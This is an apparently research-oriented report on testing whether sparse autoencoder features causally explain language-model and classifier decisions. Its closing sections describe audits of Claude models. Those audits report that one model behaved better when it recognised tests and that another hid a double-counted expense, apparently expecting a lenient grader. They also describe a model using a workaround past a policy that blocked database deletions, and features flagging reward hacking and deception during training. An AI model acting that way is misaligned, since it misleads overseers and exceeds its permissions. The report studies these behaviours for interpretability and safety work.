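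Of the four tests, only the editing test involved changing features and observing the language model's output. The near tie suggests that changing a model's answer through an SAE does not show that the SAE found the model's own units. An edit may work because several directions together cover the relevant part of the activation vector, even if none of them matches a concept.

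## Intervention tests: does the decision change when the feature changes?

Weakening or removing the insults feature can test whether Gemma would still classify the comment "You are an idiot and nobody wants you here" as breaking the rules, even if a successful edit does not show that an SAE found the model's own units.

### Ablation, steering and attribution

Let $h_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$, $z_t$ the feature's activation there and $d$ its decoder direction. Zero-ablation removes the feature's contribution:

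$$h_t' = h_t - z_t\,d.$$

Mean-ablation replaces the activation with a reference value $r$, usually the feature's average over some set of texts:

$$h_t' = h_t + (r - z_t)\,d.$$

Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction, whether or not the feature is active:

$$h_t' = h_t + c\,d.$$

All three formulas start from the original vector, so they keep the reconstruction error, unlike a replacement test. The effect of the edit is $F(h') - F(h)$, where $F$ is an output the analyst chooses, such as the log-odds that Gemma answers "yes".

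In the invented example from the beginning of the report, $h = (1.40, 1.45, 1.10)$, and the insults feature has activation 2.00 and direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Zero-ablation changes $h$ to (0.20, −0.15, 1.10), and steering with $c = 1$ changes it to (2.00, 2.25, 1.10).

Running the model again for each of thousands of features takes a long time. Attribution is a faster estimate based on the gradient $\nabla F$, which holds one slope for each number in the activation vector. Each slope gives the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. For zero-ablation, the estimate is

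$$\alpha = -\sum_t z_t\,(d \cdot \nabla_{h_t} F).$$

A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the slopes at every token. Computing each feature's attribution then takes only a multiplication and a sum. The estimate is exact if the slopes stay constant throughout the edit, but can be badly wrong otherwise.

### What "off" means in an intervention

Suppose Gemma's log-odds of answering "yes" depend on the strength $s$ of the insults direction in the vector:

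$$F = 4\min(s, 1) - 2.$$

The log-odds rise until the strength reaches 1, then level off. In the example, the strength is 2.0, equal to the feature's activation. The table shows the effect of replacing 2.0 with different reference values.

| Reference value | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (no edit) | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 |

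Any of the last three rows could be used to test what would have happened with the feature off. Setting it to zero is the obvious choice, and this reverses the verdict. But if the feature fires at 2.0 on half of all tokens in the reference texts, its mean is 1.0, and mean-ablation changes nothing. In a JumpReLU SAE with an encoder threshold of 0.5, the feature also counts as off when its score is exactly 0.5, and at that value Gemma's verdict would be a tie.

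Zero-ablation tests whether the answer depends on the feature's contribution at all, while mean-ablation tests whether it depends on how much the feature's activation on this comment differs from its typical activation. For a feature that fires at 2.0 on 1% of tokens, the mean is 0.02, so the two methods give nearly the same result. Mean-ablation also changes tokens where the feature was inactive, because it raises the activation there to $r$.

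In this example, the slope is zero when the feature's strength is 2.0, so its attribution is also zero, even though removing the feature would reverse the verdict.

A record of only whether a feature is active leaves out its activation $z_t$, which sets the size of the edit. Suppose the insults feature has an activation of 0.3 on another comment. Both comments get a 1 in the record, but zero-ablation lowers the log-odds by 4 on the first and by only 1.2 on the second, where Gemma answers "no" even without the edit.

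### Why watching a feature does not reveal its effect

Analysts usually find the features behind a behaviour by looking for activations that vary with it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this evidence cannot, in general, determine what an intervention will do.

Suppose that in every comment an analyst has seen, insults and second-person address have the same strength $x$, so the activation vector is always $(x, x)$, and the model's output is always $x$. One model might copy the insult strength to its output, and another might copy the second-person strength. The two models produce identical data, so the analyst can't tell them apart using any correlation, classifier weight or on-off record computed from it. Removing the insults direction would distinguish them, because it would set the first model's output to zero and leave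 the second model's unchanged.

The general proof works the same way. Let $\zeta$ be a direction along which the observed activation vectors do not vary, and let $x_1$ be one of those vectors. Define a second response function,

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1).$$

On every observed vector, $x - x_1$ is perpendicular to $\zeta$, so $F_\zeta$ gives the same output as $F$. But an edit $\Delta$ changes $F_\zeta$ by $\zeta \cdot \Delta$ more than it changes $F$. If the average edit has any component outside the directions in which the data vary, a suitable $\zeta$ can make the average effect on $F_\zeta$ arbitrarily large in either direction.

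In all four models that Guo and colleagues tested, the median share of a steering edit's length outside the directions in which the observed activations differed was above 99.9%. They compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length. This left at most 11 prompts in a group, and the activations in such a group can differ along at most ten directions. More prompts would cover more directions, and Guo and colleagues do not claim that activations vary in so few dimensions across all possible text.

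The proof also assumes that a very wide range of response functions is possible. But anyone with the model's weights knows which function it computes and can calculate the gradient or run the edit. The result is therefore a reason to measure a feature's effect directly instead of inferring it from the feature's firing alone.

### Three sources of the gap

Guo and colleagues also explain why a common shortcut fails. In this shortcut, an analyst fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from the feature's score at the final token, then multiplies the coefficient by the size of an edit to get an implied change. The implied change differs from the attribution by exactly the sum of three terms.

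The Stein residual compares the regression's slope across prompts with the model's average slope. In the example where the log-odds level off, a regression over comments with strengths from 0 to 3 would have a positive slope, even though the model's slope is zero on every comment with a strength above 1.

Another part of the gap is the omitted-variable term. It arises partly because the feature's regression coefficient includes the effects of whatever varies with the feature, as second-person address does with insults. The term also covers edits to tokens that the regression doesn't use. If the regression uses only the final token, and the insults feature is active on "idiot" but not on that token, the regression predicts that ablating the feature will have no effect.

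The edit-gradient covariance matters when the size of the edit varies between prompts, as it does in ablation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on one comment, where the output's sensitivity to it is 0, and an activation of 0 on another, where the sensitivity is 1. Ablating the feature changes the output on neither comment, but multiplying the average activation (1) by the average sensitivity (0.5) gives an estimated average drop of 0.5. In steering, the edit is the same on every prompt, so the covariance is zero.

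### The "Turkish" example and the results on four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2, using one SAE for each model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers, and they measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected most of the features with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how strongly each feature is associated with an output while accounting for correlations among the features.

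When the larger Gemma model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak", it gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI ranked feature 102779 first among the 39 features it selected for this task, but removing it only raised the probability to 0.353. Removing feature 99439, which FDFI ranked 23rd, raised the probability to 0.403, although the edit vector was only a quarter as long. The gradient predicted both changes closely.

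Both features were active on the prompt, so an on-off record would give each of them a 1. An analyst who cited feature 99439 as a reason for the answer "Turkish" would be wrong, because the feature made that answer less likely. It was also active on similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, where removing it raised the probability of the right answer by 0.014 and 0.007. The record would show a 1 for this feature on all three prompts, even though its effects differed by a factor of seven.

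Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, and considered only tasks where attribution had found the more influential features. The example shows that this can happen, but how often it happens has to be judged from the figures for all prompts. None of the ablations changed the model's most likely answer.

Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted whether the correct answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The regression was right in only 17% to 35%. This is worse than guessing, mainly because the regression predicts exactly zero when a feature is inactive at the final token, and Guo and colleagues count a zero as wrong. The low score therefore does not mean that correlations usually point in the wrong direction.

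Averaging each feature over the whole prompt removed nearly all of the zeros, so regressions on these averages give a fairer comparison. The changes implied by these regressions still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16% to 54% of features. Attribution predicted the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was above 0.9 for GPT-2 and Llama, but about 0.6 for the two Gemma models.

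For steering, attribution matched the measured effects almost perfectly when the steps were small. This is expected, because these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and the slopes hardly change over such a short distance. The regression coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. When Guo and colleagues instead added five times a feature's maximum activation, the attribution differed from the measured effect by more than half the attribution's own size for 39% to 74% of features, depending on the model and how they had selected the features.

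The effects of single features also don't simply add up. On the Italy prompt, the gradient predicted that removing either of two sets of ten features would make "Italian" more likely. But removing one set lowered the probability of "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.562, and removing the other lowered it to 0.593.

Observed activations can still suggest which features to test. Guo and colleagues chose sets of features by several methods and measured the effects of ablating them on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI, which uses only observed data, in 23 of the 28, but the average difference was not statistically clear.

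### Removing features that respond to one word

It is often unclear which output a feature should affect. For a feature that responds to a single word, the natural choice is that word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Cho and colleagues identified such features by their decoder directions, set them to zero wherever they were active, and measured the change in the word's logit. For comparison, they removed other features of the same SAE with similar activation strengths.

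They repeated this for 208 combinations of layer, language model and SAE. In 178 of them, removing the single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the others. Removing features in late layers had a larger direct effect on the output, while removing them in early layers caused more disturbance in the layers that followed.

A statistically significant effect can be very small. Lowering a word's logit by $\delta$ multiplies the odds of that word by $e^{-\delta}$ if the other logits stay the same. The median fall in the logit for Gemma Scope features in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was 0.0024, which leaves the odds at 99.8% of their original value. For Llama Scope features in Llama 3.1 it was 0.374, which leaves the odds at 69%.

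These measurements come from tokens where the feature is active. If a feature is active on the word "cloud", the model's score for "cloud" at that token is its score for "cloud" appearing again as the next word. The experiment therefore shows that many such features contribute to an output, but people rarely want an explanation of a model's decision to repeat a word.

The size of the effect also depends on the SAE. At one layer of Gemma 2, Cho and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with different values of $k$. The average drop in the logit shrank from 0.152 at $k = 25$ to 0.036 at $k = 100$, perhaps because each feature accounts for less of the vector when more of them are active. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend. At layer 22, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the word's logit by 0.38 with a Gemma Scope SAE and by 2.72 with a BatchTopK SAE for the same model. Reports of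 these effects therefore need to name the SAE as well as the word.

### Redundant or irrelevant

Cho and colleagues also measure what they call recovery. They convert the edited layer's activation vector directly into token scores, a method called the logit lens, and check the word's rank among all tokens. They count the feature as recovered if the rank is no more than about twice what it was before the ablation. For the Llama Scope SAEs, 96% to 98% of features met this standard. They take this as a sign of redundancy, meaning that other features carry the same information.

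They tested Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek-R1 model, and they tested no other SAE family on either, so the result does not compare SAE families on the same base model, although their abstract presents it that way. The differences between SAE families that were tested on the same model are less striking.

| Language model | Gemma Scope SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 91% | 68% |
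| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 71% | 68% |
| Both, features matched by word | 66% | 68% |

The two SAE families differ clearly only in the first row. That difference was no longer significant once Cho and colleagues compared features for the same words.

A stable rank is also weak evidence of redundancy, because removing an irrelevant feature leaves the rank stable too. For example, removing the comparison features had almost no effect on the word's logit, and their recovery rate was almost exactly 100%. The Llama 3.1 features are probably not irrelevant, since removing them caused the largest median fall in the logit of any full-depth test, even though the word kept roughly the same rank. But "recovery" is a misleading name for this, because Cho and colleagues measured the rank at the layer they had just edited, before any later layer could compensate.

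An analyst can separate the two explanations by removing features together. Suppose an insults feature and a feature for the word "idiot" are both active on a comment, and Gemma classifies the comment as breaking the rules.

| Features removed | Answer if either feature is enough | Answer if neither matters |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Insults | Yes | Yes |
| "Idiot" | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No | Yes |

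Removing one feature at a time gives the same results in the middle and right-hand columns. In the middle column, either feature alone is enough to produce the answer, so the analyst should report them as a pair. In the right-hand column, neither feature belongs in the explanation.

The compute needed to test every pair grows quickly with the number of active features. If 100 features are active, there are 4,950 pairs, and the information may be spread over more than two features. The analyst can start with groups of features whose labels or decoder directions are similar. When a group is ablated together, the random ablation used for comparison has to match the size of the whole group's edit.

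### Features that detect and features that drive

A feature's label is usually based on the texts that activate it, so the label describes what the encoder responds to and may contain little information about how the decoder direction affects the output.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov score a feature's input and output roles separately. They use the logit lens to find the tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score measures how well these tokens match the ones that activate the feature. The output score measures how well they match the way steering the feature changes the model's text.

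Features with high output scores were much better for steering. Features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept the researchers wanted to promote. The experiments steered one feature at a time in residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2, so groups of features, or features from other parts of the network, may behave differently.

One feature might fire whenever Gemma reads an insult, while another fires just before Gemma writes one and makes insulting words more likely. Both could be labeled "insults". Adding more of the second would make Gemma's text ruder, but adding more of the first might not. When a moderator asks Gemma for a verdict, the feature that most directly promotes the word "yes" might be labeled "agreement" and have nothing to do with insults.

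A feature that detects insults may still affect the verdict even if steering it doesn't make the model produce insults. Later layers might use its contribution to activate the feature that promotes "yes", and ablating it would then change the answer. Poor steering therefore can't rule a feature out as part of an explanation, and the analyst still has to test it on the output in question. The same test is needed when a feature has a good label, because Quirke and colleagues found that features with accurate labels mostly mattered no more to a model's predictions than others.

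A concept's influence may also be spread over several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. The paper compares the features' decoder directions with the direction of a linear classifier trained to detect the behaviour. Features with directions similar to the classifier's tended to steer about equally well, so adding them to the selection may help. The paper connects this result with feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several more specific features.

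### Ablation inside text classifiers

The clearest test of whether active features explain a classification is to remove them while the language model is classifying. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, did this with seven language models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters. They adapted each model to perform four classification tasks itself: sorting news by topic, judging film reviews, detecting offensive tweets and identifying the sentiment of tweets.

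ClassifSAE trains an SAE on the classification texts themselves, using one vector per text. In models that generate text, this vector comes from the token just before the label and already contains information about the whole text, so no pooling is needed. A small classifier is trained along with the SAE to reproduce the language model's label from a subset of the features, which encourages that subset to contain what matters for the task. A penalty discourages features from being active on more than 10% of texts.

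To measure a feature's effect, they compare the model's output on the reconstruction $\hat h$ with its output on $\hat h_{\setminus j}$, the reconstruction without feature $j$. The simplest measure is whether the label flips:

$$\Delta f_j = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{label}(\hat h) \neq \text{label}(\hat h_{\setminus j})\big].$$

They also use the change in accuracy and the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TVD}_j = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|p_y - p'_y\right|,$$

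where $p_y$ and $p'_y$ are the probabilities of label $y$ before and after the ablation. If the probability of "offensive" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and that of "not offensive" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the distance is 0.3, but the label does not flip. Accuracy is the least useful of the three for explaining decisions, since flips from wrong to right can cancel flips from right to wrong.

Averaging over all texts makes a rare feature look unimportant. If a feature is active on 10% of texts and removing it flips the label on 15% of those, the flip rate over all texts is only 1.5%. Le Bail and colleagues therefore also average over only the texts on which the feature is active. This is the relevant figure for someone who sees that a feature is active and wants to know whether it affected the label.

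Each method supplied 20 features. The table gives the range over the seven language models, with each figure averaged over the four tasks.

| Method | Label flips when an active feature is removed | Texts on which a feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 2–16% | 18–45% |
| ClassifSAE | 10–18% | 8–10% |
| HI-Concept | 7–34% | 39–62% |

HI-Concept, an earlier method that doesn't use an SAE, explicitly rewards features during training for influencing the output, so its high flip rates are expected. But texts that share a HI-Concept feature are less similar, as measured by a separate model, than texts that share a ClassifSAE feature. Training features for influence alone can therefore make them harder to describe.

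Even with ClassifSAE, removing an active feature left the label unchanged at least 82% of the time on average. A record of which features were active would therefore include many that did not individually decide the label. Some of these may still have made the model more confident or been redundant with others.

The flip rates may also overstate the features' importance in the original model. Le Bail and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction, after discarding the reconstruction error and all features outside the 20. If the discarded part contained a second copy of the information, the model could not use it. The ClassifSAE reconstruction gave the same label as the original vector for 96% to 98% of texts, so it preserved enough information to produce most decisions, but the original vector could still have contained a second copy. Repeating the ablation on the original vector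 would test for this.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues used attribution to find networks of features that affect one another and the output, and then edited those networks. In one application, they corrected a classifier that predicts people's professions by removing features that appeared to represent gender. This is stronger evidence for an explanation than a high flip rate, because the features' apparent meanings also predicted how the classifier would change without them. The evidence applies to the removed features as a group, and any one of them might have had little effect alone.

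## Case studies: reading classifiers and audited models through their features

Marks and colleagues tested their interpretation of the gender features by removing those features. Many studies of working systems lack this step. In those studies, an analyst notes which features are active when the system makes a decision, and the explanation depends on how reliable that observation is.

### A news classifier

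*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* presents SAEfarer, a tool that helps people look for patterns of this kind. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini demonstrate it on a version of BERT, an early language model from Google, that sorts news articles into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Their SAE has 6,144 features and a TopK encoder with $k = 8$, so eight features fire on each token. An article counts as activating a feature if the feature fires on at least one token, so a 50-token article can have up to 400 active features.

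For each feature, SAEfarer takes the articles that activate it and counts how often the classifier gave each topic to articles of each true topic. Users can then rank the features by a share such as

$$P(\text{predicted business, truly science} \mid \text{feature on}),$$

which picks out features that accompany one particular mistake. Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature associated with this mistake, along with features that fire on hostages, Nintendo consoles and emotions in financial news. Some of the features associated with the "world" topic were spurious or hard to interpret.

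Another feature activates on sports statistics, and the classifier correctly labels most articles that activate it as sports. The classifier gives sports a high probability whether the activation is weak or strong, so recording only whether the feature is active loses little information here. But articles with match statistics also contain team names and scores, so the counts could look the same if the classifier relied on the team names and ignored the statistics. Kerrigan and colleagues say that their rankings are correlational and do not show whether a concept affects the predictions. In the text classifiers that Le Bail and colleagues studied, removing an active feature usually left the label unchanged.

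A high share can also be due to chance if few articles activate the feature. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 6% of all articles. If a feature is unrelated to these errors and active in only five articles, there is a 3% chance that the classifier got at least two of them wrong. Among 1,000 such features, about 32 would have an error rate of 40% or more. SAEfarer shows how often each feature is active, so users can at least see when a ranking is based on very few articles.

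The rankings also treat weak and strong firings alike. One feature fires most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. Another fires most strongly on the Space Shuttle and more weakly on "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. It also fires weakly on a mention of the USS Enterprise, which the paper takes to be the aircraft carrier. However, the snippet comes from a science and technology article that compares something to the Enterprise, which could just as well mean the spaceship in *Star Trek*, in which case the firing would fit the spacecraft label.

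Five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability each had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier with SAEfarer, and they ran into similar difficulties. Some found features with high error rates, but the snippets were too short to tell whether the classifier had made a mistake or the article was mislabeled in the dataset. A snippet copied into the tool's test box could also produce different activations, because a token's activation vector depends on words outside the snippet. Most of the students wanted to see every feature active on a given text. Anyone explaining a single decision would need this too, but SAEfarer is designed for examining one feature at a time.

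The students gave SAEfarer an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which corresponds to "good". The evaluation did not test whether their conclusions about the classifier were correct, and some students doubted the quality of the SAEs. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest several improvements, such as ignoring padding tokens, which are added to bring short texts up to a fixed length. Like start-of-text markers, padding tokens can turn a feature on in many articles at once.

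### An image classifier

In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto present TEXTER, a method that describes in words why an image classifier chose a class. TEXTER selects features by their contribution to the decision, whereas an earlier method, Text-To-Concept, matches the classifier's representation of the whole image to text. For a photograph that the classifier had labelled "cat", Text-To-Concept returned "cushions" and TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

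TEXTER uses a TopK SAE with eight features for every number in the classifier's final vector, and Yamauchi and colleagues keep the top 10% of those features active. ResNet-50, one of the classifiers they studied, has a final vector of 2,048 numbers, so its SAE has 16,384 features, and about 1,638 are active on every image. A list that long would not explain much, so TEXTER scores each feature's contribution to the chosen class and keeps only the six highest.

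The scoring method, integrated gradients, increases all the features in small steps from zero to their actual values. It averages the slope of the class score along the way and multiplies this by the feature's activation. If a single linear layer turns the final vector into class scores, as is usual in these classifiers, the slope never changes and the contribution of feature $j$ to class $c$ is

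$$s_j = z_j\,(w_c \cdot d_j),$$

where $w_c$ holds the layer's weights for the class. This is exactly how far the class score would fall if the analyst set the feature to zero. The SAE's reconstruction error makes no difference, because in a linear layer each contribution is independent of the rest of the vector. This part of TEXTER therefore has much better causal support than SAEfarer's rankings.

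A feature that contributes a lot to one class score may not affect the choice between two classes. Suppose a "fur" feature adds 2 to the score for "cat" and 2 to the score for "dog", while a "whiskers" feature adds 1 to "cat" and nothing to "dog". TEXTER would rank fur first, although removing it would not change the difference between the two scores. To explain why the classifier chose "cat" over "dog", an analyst should rank features by their effect on that difference.

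TEXTER describes the six features in words by first generating an image that activates them as strongly as possible. It then uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, to compare this image with about 130 short phrases per class, and returns the best matches. Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the classifier put the generated images in the same class as the original photographs.

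| Classifier | Images generated without an SAE | Images generated from SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

For the two transformers (the last two rows), six SAE features worked far better than six of the classifier's own neurons. For the other classifiers, all convolutional networks, the SAE made the results worse. A high figure shows that strongly activating the chosen features is enough to produce the class. But a generated image may activate them much more strongly than the photograph did, and the test does not show whether the classifier needed them to recognize the photograph.

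The evidence for the phrases is weaker. Language models write the candidate phrases after being told which class the classifier predicted, so even a phrase picked at random will often sound reasonable. In the main comparison, Yamauchi and colleagues measured how well each method's phrases matched images generated by TEXTER, which gives TEXTER an advantage. When they compared the phrases with the original photographs, Text-To-Concept scored higher for every classifier. They expected this because Text-To-Concept is meant to describe the whole image.

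Yamauchi and colleagues also tested the phrases by editing photographs. For each phrase, another model marked the matching parts of the photograph. They gradually deleted those parts, or inserted them into a blank image, and tracked the classifier's score for the class. TEXTER did better than randomly chosen phrases for all five classifiers, by 0.008 to 0.042 on insertion and 0.020 to 0.050 on deletion. The random phrases scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on insertion. A small gap is not surprising, because random phrases for the right class also tend to point to the right object. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish between phrases such as "cat body" and "striped pattern" when both cover the same part of the image.

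In one example, a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, and TEXTER's phrases for the mistaken class included "slender antennae". Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the classifier took twig-like pieces of the background for an insect's limbs. This is a useful hypothesis, and removing the twigs from the photograph would test it. But the phrase could also have come from the artificial image, which shows what a stick-insect feature responds to most strongly, not necessarily what activated it in this photograph. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) similarly argues that such images can include elements that played no direct part in the decision, and proposes measuring influence on the prediction directly within the classifier.

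### Claude's awareness of being tested

Anthropic has used SAE features to audit its Claude language models. One concern in these audits is that a model might behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses Anthropic's experiments on this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over the later stages of training, the model became more aware of evaluations, and evaluation-related features, including one labelled "AI safety", were active more often. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model along these features' directions.

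The increase in activity is a correlation, and only the steering experiments test whether the features affect behaviour. The increase could occur because later versions of the model more often write that a scenario looks like a test. Features that respond to those words would then fire more often, just as some supposed reasoning features responded to "wait". Running all the versions on the same text would remove this difference in wording.

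*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate in one evaluation rose from 0% to 8% after researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness vector from its activations. This suggests that the model had misbehaved less because it recognized the test. The result can't be credited to a particular SAE feature, however, because researchers can also compute such a vector without an SAE, by subtracting the model's average activations on ordinary text from its average activations on tests. As with ablation, the result is more convincing if random vectors of the same length do not raise the rate as much.

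In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic lists SAE features among several interpretability methods it tried as practical tools for investigating behaviour. The others included attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model's computation influence one another, and activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

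*Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson) describes how Anthropic typically uses SAEs in safety work. Researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves in a concerning way, then identify important active features to investigate, such as features for distress or evaluation awareness. This is a sensible way to generate hypotheses, but starting from bad behaviour can make a common feature look significant. If a feature is active in 95% of ordinary transcripts, finding it in all 20 concerning ones is weak evidence that the feature is related to the behaviour, because it would be active in all of 20 ordinary transcripts about 36% of the time.

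### Monitoring a model during training

Anthropic also used features to find transcripts when it examined Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of its *System Card* (April 2026). *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the card, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and tracked features for concepts such as reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the summary, the system flagged transcripts with activations at the 99th percentile. These included cases of strategic manipulation, bypassed security and rule-breaking accompanied by features for guilt.

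A quantile cut-off largely fixes in advance how often each feature counts as active. If this cut-off applies to each feature's highest activation in a transcript, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts, however well or badly the model behaves, and 100 independent features would together flag about 63%. If it applies to single tokens, most long transcripts would probably contain at least one token above it, so the system would need another rule to select a manageable number.

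Reading the flagged transcripts measures the monitor's precision but not its sensitivity. To estimate sensitivity, the developers would need either to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, or to find bad behaviour by another method and count how much of it the monitor had flagged.

Like the classifiers that predict a model's mistakes, the monitor can give useful warnings even if none of its features influence the model. Using the same features to explain the behaviour is riskier, because guilt features could accompany rule-breaking without contributing to it. They might even have made it less likely. *White-Box Interpretability* also reports steering experiments in which vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced them, and guilt is a negative emotion. These experiments used emotion vectors instead of the monitor's SAE features,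 so they don't show what the guilt features did. Ablating those features in the flagged transcripts would test this more directly.

### Descriptions in place of features

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, instead examines the model's internals with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates the activations at each token into a short description. An NLA has no fixed dictionary of features, so nothing has to be active or inactive, and no one needs to label features one by one.

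Anthropic gave the NLA to a Claude-based investigator and had it examine transcripts that other monitors had flagged as concerning. The investigator looked for places where the NLA's descriptions conflicted with the model's written reasoning or included information the model had not expressed. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of Opus 5, and all the activations came from a version earlier than the released one.

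In one transcript, the model was checking expenses and found that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and mention the overlap. For those tokens, the NLA produced descriptions such as "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt had not mentioned a grader. The model's final answer gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

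In another case, a policy had blocked the model from deleting rows in a database. The model considered handing the task back to the user but used a workaround instead. The NLA's descriptions from just before the workaround suggested that the user had already approved the deletion, though the user had not.

Both descriptions give a reason for what the model did next, and a reader might find them more persuasive than a feature number with a two-word label. But *White-Box Interpretability* warns that the similar tool used on Mythos Preview can make things up. It reports that the auditors gave more weight to a concept that the tool mentioned consistently at many tokens. Consistency makes a random error less likely, but the tool could still make the same mistake at every token.

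Anthropic's section on Opus 5's internals reports no ablation or steering. It also gives no comparison with ordinary transcripts, so it is unclear how often the NLA's output mentions a lenient grader when the model does report the problem. In the expenses example, the model may have left out the overlap because it expected the grader not to care, or it may have represented a grader throughout the task and forgotten to mention the overlap. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by suppressing the grader representation at those tokens, generating the answer many times, and checking whether the model mentions the overlap more often.
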